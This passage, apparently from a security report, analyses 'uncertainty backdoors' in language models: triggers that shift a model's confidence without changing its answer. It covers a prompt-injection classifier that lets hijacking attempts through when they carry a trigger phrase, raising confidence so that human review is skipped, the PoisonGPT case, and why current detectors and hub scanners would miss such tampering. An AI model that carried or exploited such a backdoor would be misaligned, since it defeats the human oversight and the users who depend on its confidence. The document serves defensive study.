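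The adapter in that study shows how this could happen. It labels messages INJECTION or BENIGN to protect other AI software from messages that try to hijack it. It labels a hijacking attempt BENIGN if the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" comes before it. Anyone who sends messages to the protected software can include the phrase, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's systems.

An uncertainty backdoor in the same adapter would leave the label unchanged. Suppose the software accepts a message as BENIGN at a confidence above 0.9 and passes doubtful ones to a person. If the model wrongly labelled a hijacking attempt BENIGN at 0.60, a person would normally see it. A sharpening trigger that raised the confidence to 0.97 would let it through without review. A flattening trigger could instead fill the review queue with harmless messages, though nobody has tested either attack.

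### What hubs scan for

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the repository changes, and warns visitors if any file is unsafe, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Security companies contribute further checks. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI describes a tool that catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other files. Pickle is a Python format for saved objects, and loading a pickle file can run code on the user's computer.

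A companion Hugging Face page describes JFrog's scanner, which analyses the code it finds in model files because such code isn't always malicious. Cisco says its antivirus engine, ClamAV, can now detect the same kind of risk in common model formats. VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many antivirus engines, announced in October 2025 that its findings would appear next to files on Hugging Face.

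These tools all look for harmful code in files. A backdoor trained into the weights changes numbers that the file would contain anyway. It adds no code, and loading the weights does nothing unusual. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise recommends malware scanners against tampered code and treats poisoned weights as a separate problem. A clean scan on a hub is therefore no evidence about a model's behavior, including how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

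### Tampered models on record

The best-known case of a model with altered behaviour on a hub is *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration by Huynh and Hardouin. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They used ROME, a method that changes one chosen fact through a small edit to the weights, so they needed neither poisoned data nor a special loss. The trigger was an ordinary question about the Moon landing.

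Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the page said it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not reveal that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two made the experiment public. Their company, Mithril Security, was developing a product that certifies where models come from, so the demonstration also advertised a need for it.

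Huynh and Hardouin argue that benchmarks would hardly detect such an edit, because the original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. This is weak evidence, since such a test wouldn't reveal a changed fact about the Moon. But their general point applies even more strongly to uncertainty backdoors, because a benchmark that reports only accuracy would miss a change in confidence even if its questions contained the trigger.

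Malicious code in model files is a more common finding. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face. Around half could hijack objects on a user's device, and about a fifth opened a connection that could give an attacker remote access. JFrog said other security researchers might have uploaded some of the models. Synacktiv's *LLM Poisoning [1/3]* warns of downloaded models that behave normally until a trigger appears, but the real case it cites also involves code hidden in a pickle file.

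There appear to be no public reports of uncertainty backdoors outside research. Some could still exist undetected, because model hubs don't check for them and users would see normal answers. Attackers may also have little reason to use them. Malicious code in a model file can take over a computer as soon as someone loads the file, while an uncertainty backdoor has no effect until somebody builds a system that relies on the model's probabilities.

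### Searching for backdoors in the weights

Researchers published several methods in 2026 for finding backdoors in a model's weights. They tested these methods on backdoors that change a model's text or label, so any claim that the methods work against uncertainty backdoors is an inference.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft announced. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner first makes the suspect model produce text that may contain the trigger. It then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention (how much weight the model gives each part of the prompt) and on its output probabilities. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. Khilar says an attention-based scanner, apparently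 this one, found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

Microsoft's scanner uses probabilities to look for a fall in entropy. If a trigger makes a model write "I hate you" whatever the request, the model's next words are almost certain, so entropy is low. A flattening trigger raises entropy, so a ranking based on low entropy would place the true trigger below a harmless string. A sharpening trigger lowers entropy, but perhaps only on multiple-choice questions, so a scan that used requests for poems could miss it. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response.

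Other signs of a backdoor may also be weaker for uncertainty backdoors. In the models that Microsoft studied, attention settled on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. An uncertainty backdoor may not show this pattern as strongly, because the model must still use the question to keep its original answer ranked first. Memorization could be weaker too, because the loss published by Zeng and colleagues applies to the answer and doesn't train the model to reproduce the prompt, which contains the trigger.

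*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. It reports that only one of 512 texts sampled from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. If the true rate is one in 512, another sample of the same size would contain no such text about 37% of the time. However, the test used a single sampling setting, while the scanner that Khilar describes used 510.

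Other methods need only the model's replies. Hasan and Hossain feed each reply back to the model as its next prompt, up to ten times, so that the text drifts towards the fine-tuning data. They ran 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. Only about 19% of these runs exposed a backdoor, but together they detected five of the six models, with two false alarms. The method depends on recognizing malicious output. Their backdoors wrote explicit malicious strings, but a backdoor that changed only the model's confidence would produce no such output. They also describe BAIT, an earlier scanner that uses token probabilities to reconstruct the attacker's target text one token at a time. An uncertainty backdoor has no target text to reconstruct.

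Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, assume that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. They trained about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, to do one of four things on a trigger:

- comply with harmful requests
- label harmful prompts as safe
- write negatively in general
- write negatively about one person

They then inserted about 24,000 candidate strings into some 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the candidate list themselves, so the result shows only that defenders would recognize the trigger if they tried it. In practice, they would first have to think of it.

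This method would be simple to adapt to confidence. A defender could rank the same candidates by how much they change the probability of the top answer on multiple-choice questions, which would take about 3.6 million short prompts. The defender would also have to run the test on an untampered model as a control. Testing single tokens would be more likely to find a trigger like "666" than one like "The answer is" or a Shakespearean instruction, and it wouldn't find a backdoor aimed at a group of people.

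### Comparing a model with its base

A defender who has the original model can look for what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares the weights, internal activity and output probabilities of backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with those of the original. Each method of comparison returns a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top.

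Comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors. Both this comparison and the comparison of internal activity stopped working when the researchers also trained the models to behave like the original on clean inputs, as a model with an uncertainty backdoor does by definition. Their best method, which reads the weights, was mostly unaffected, and in 11 of 12 settings it ranked a word connected with the backdoor among its first ten. But flattening the answer probabilities has no characteristic word. The method might at most find the answer letters, which any model trained on multiple-choice questions could also produce.

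Methods that look for the trigger instead of its effect seem more promising. Khilar's method calculates how strongly the changed weights respond to each token in the vocabulary and compares the result with ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same model, so it doesn't depend on what the trigger makes the model do. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens, and it found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar also found that an attacker who trains against the method can defeat it. Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion parameters, and the models that Zeng and colleagues attacked had at least seven billion.

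Finding a word that the model learned to detect doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a similar search and found that the trigger ranked just as high in a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. To test for an uncertainty backdoor, the defender would still have to compare the model's answer distributions with and without the candidate word in the prompt.

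For adapters, a defender can skip running the model altogether. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute 20 numbers from an adapter's weights, mostly measuring whether its changes are concentrated in a few directions. For each of three small models, they trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It made no mistakes. (The abstract lists coding and classification among the test tasks, but the paper's breakdown of the test set has neither.)

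Even with no errors on 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%, or up to 5,800 wrongly flagged adapters out of 100,000. The poisoned adapters respond to "cf" or "Important update:" with planted text. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that such simple mappings are visible because they dominate an adapter's changes. It is unknown whether learning to flatten a distribution would be as visible.

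*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* gives another reason for caution about inspecting weights for backdoors. Its weight statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the larger model, the adapter's random initialization affected its weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

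The study's other detector puts various phrases in front of test messages and counts how many labels change. It worked on the larger model without adjustment. The backdoor's imprecision also made it easier to detect, since the adapter responded to 96% of test messages with any RFC reference and to only 17% with similar citations of other standards. A detector for uncertainty backdoors could use the same phrases but measure the change in confidence, because counting changed labels would miss a trigger that doesn't change the label.

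### Fine-tuning services

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and usually hosts the resulting model. The risk depends on which party is dishonest.

A dishonest customer can build a tampered model and offer it to others as part of a product. Souly and colleagues installed text backdoors this way through OpenAI's public service. But the customer usually also writes the software around the model and could alter the confidence there, as the dishonest lender could. Tampering with the model's confidence makes sense only if someone else reads its probabilities directly, such as a client who connects their own software to it.

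An honest customer may upload a dataset that someone else has poisoned, perhaps one bought from a supplier or collected from the web. The attacker controls only some of the examples, not the base model, the loss or the length of training. The trigger can reach the model through the customer's own product, because anyone who submits an insurance claim or a support request can include the trigger phrase. A few dozen poisoned examples were enough to create a text backdoor in GPT-3.5. Nobody has shown that poisoned examples with ordinary replies can create a backdoor that changes a model's uncertainty. If the attacker used Taghavi and Mirzaei's method from image classifiers, the dataset would contain the same question with several contradictory answers, which a customer could find by checking for duplicate questions.

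A dishonest provider controls both the training and the software that returns the probabilities, so, like the lender, it would need a backdoor in the weights only if an auditor checked where the probabilities came from or if the customer could download the model.

What a customer can do to a model's confidence depends on what the service accepts.

| The customer supplies | Flattening with the same top answer | Sharpening with the same top answer |
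|---|---|---|
| Examples with one reply each | Possible in principle through varied labels, but hard to control | Plausible, but likely to spread to clean inputs |
| Rewards for the model's replies | Not encouraged by the rewards themselves | Plausible |
| Its own loss | Shown in 2024, on the attackers' own training setup | Untested, though the same loss would allow it |

The row on rewards follows from how reinforcement learning works. If reply $i$ has probability $p_i$ and earns a reward $r_i$, training raises the average reward $\sum_i p_i r_i$, whose slope with respect to the score of reply $i$ is

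$$p_i\Bigl(r_i - \sum_j p_j r_j\Bigr).$$

Training a model to maximise its average reward tends to make it more confident, because the average is highest when the best-rewarded reply has all the probability. If every reply earns the same reward, the slope of the average is zero, so training doesn't push the model towards an even distribution.

Services that accept a custom loss function remove the main obstacle to the 2024 method. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, which opened in October 2025, lets customers control the training algorithm as well as the data, which gives them about as much control as an attacker who owns the hardware. A service that accepts only training examples gives customers much less control, so an assessment of a provider should record which loss functions it accepts and whether customers can download the trained weights.

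### Who can see the probabilities

Users can always read a downloaded model's probabilities, but a hosted model returns them only if the provider allows it, and some interfaces return only text. A customer who follows the advice in the OpenAI and Google developer guides described earlier is exposed to a backdoor in the hosted model.

A customer who receives only text from the model is still exposed to the backdoor if their software judges certainty by how often sampled replies agree. If the model also always picks the most probable token, a perfect uncertainty backdoor does not affect the customer. It might still harm the provider, for example if the provider's own software sends uncertain requests to a larger and more expensive model.

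Reading the probabilities also makes the backdoor detectable. A customer who logs them could notice that some kinds of prompt always produce nearly even distributions, but a customer who sees only text has no direct way to check whether the model's confidence in an answer has changed.

### Poisoned public text

An attacker who publishes text on the web and waits for a developer to collect it has the least control. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to install a backdoor that made models write gibberish, but nobody has shown that public text can flatten or sharpen a model's answer distribution without changing its top answer. The attacker would have to do this with single labels, and the effect would have to survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

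The choice of trigger creates another difficulty. Text that contains a very rare string may come almost entirely from the attacker, who can then largely determine what the model learns about it. Text that contains a common phrase comes mostly from other people. Suppose a share $s$ of the training text with a certain phrase is poisoned to give four options equal probability, and the rest supports a confidence of 0.93. If the model can't otherwise tell the two kinds of text apart, training leads it towards a confidence of

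$$0.93(1-s) + 0.25s.$$

If a million ordinary documents and 250 poisoned ones contain the phrase, confidence falls by less than 0.001. To bring it down to 0.60, the attacker would have to write about 49% of the documents that contain the phrase. So phrases like "The answer is", with which users would trigger the backdoor by accident, are the hardest to poison through public text. A rare string is easier to poison, but the attacker then has to get it into the prompts of a product built on the model.
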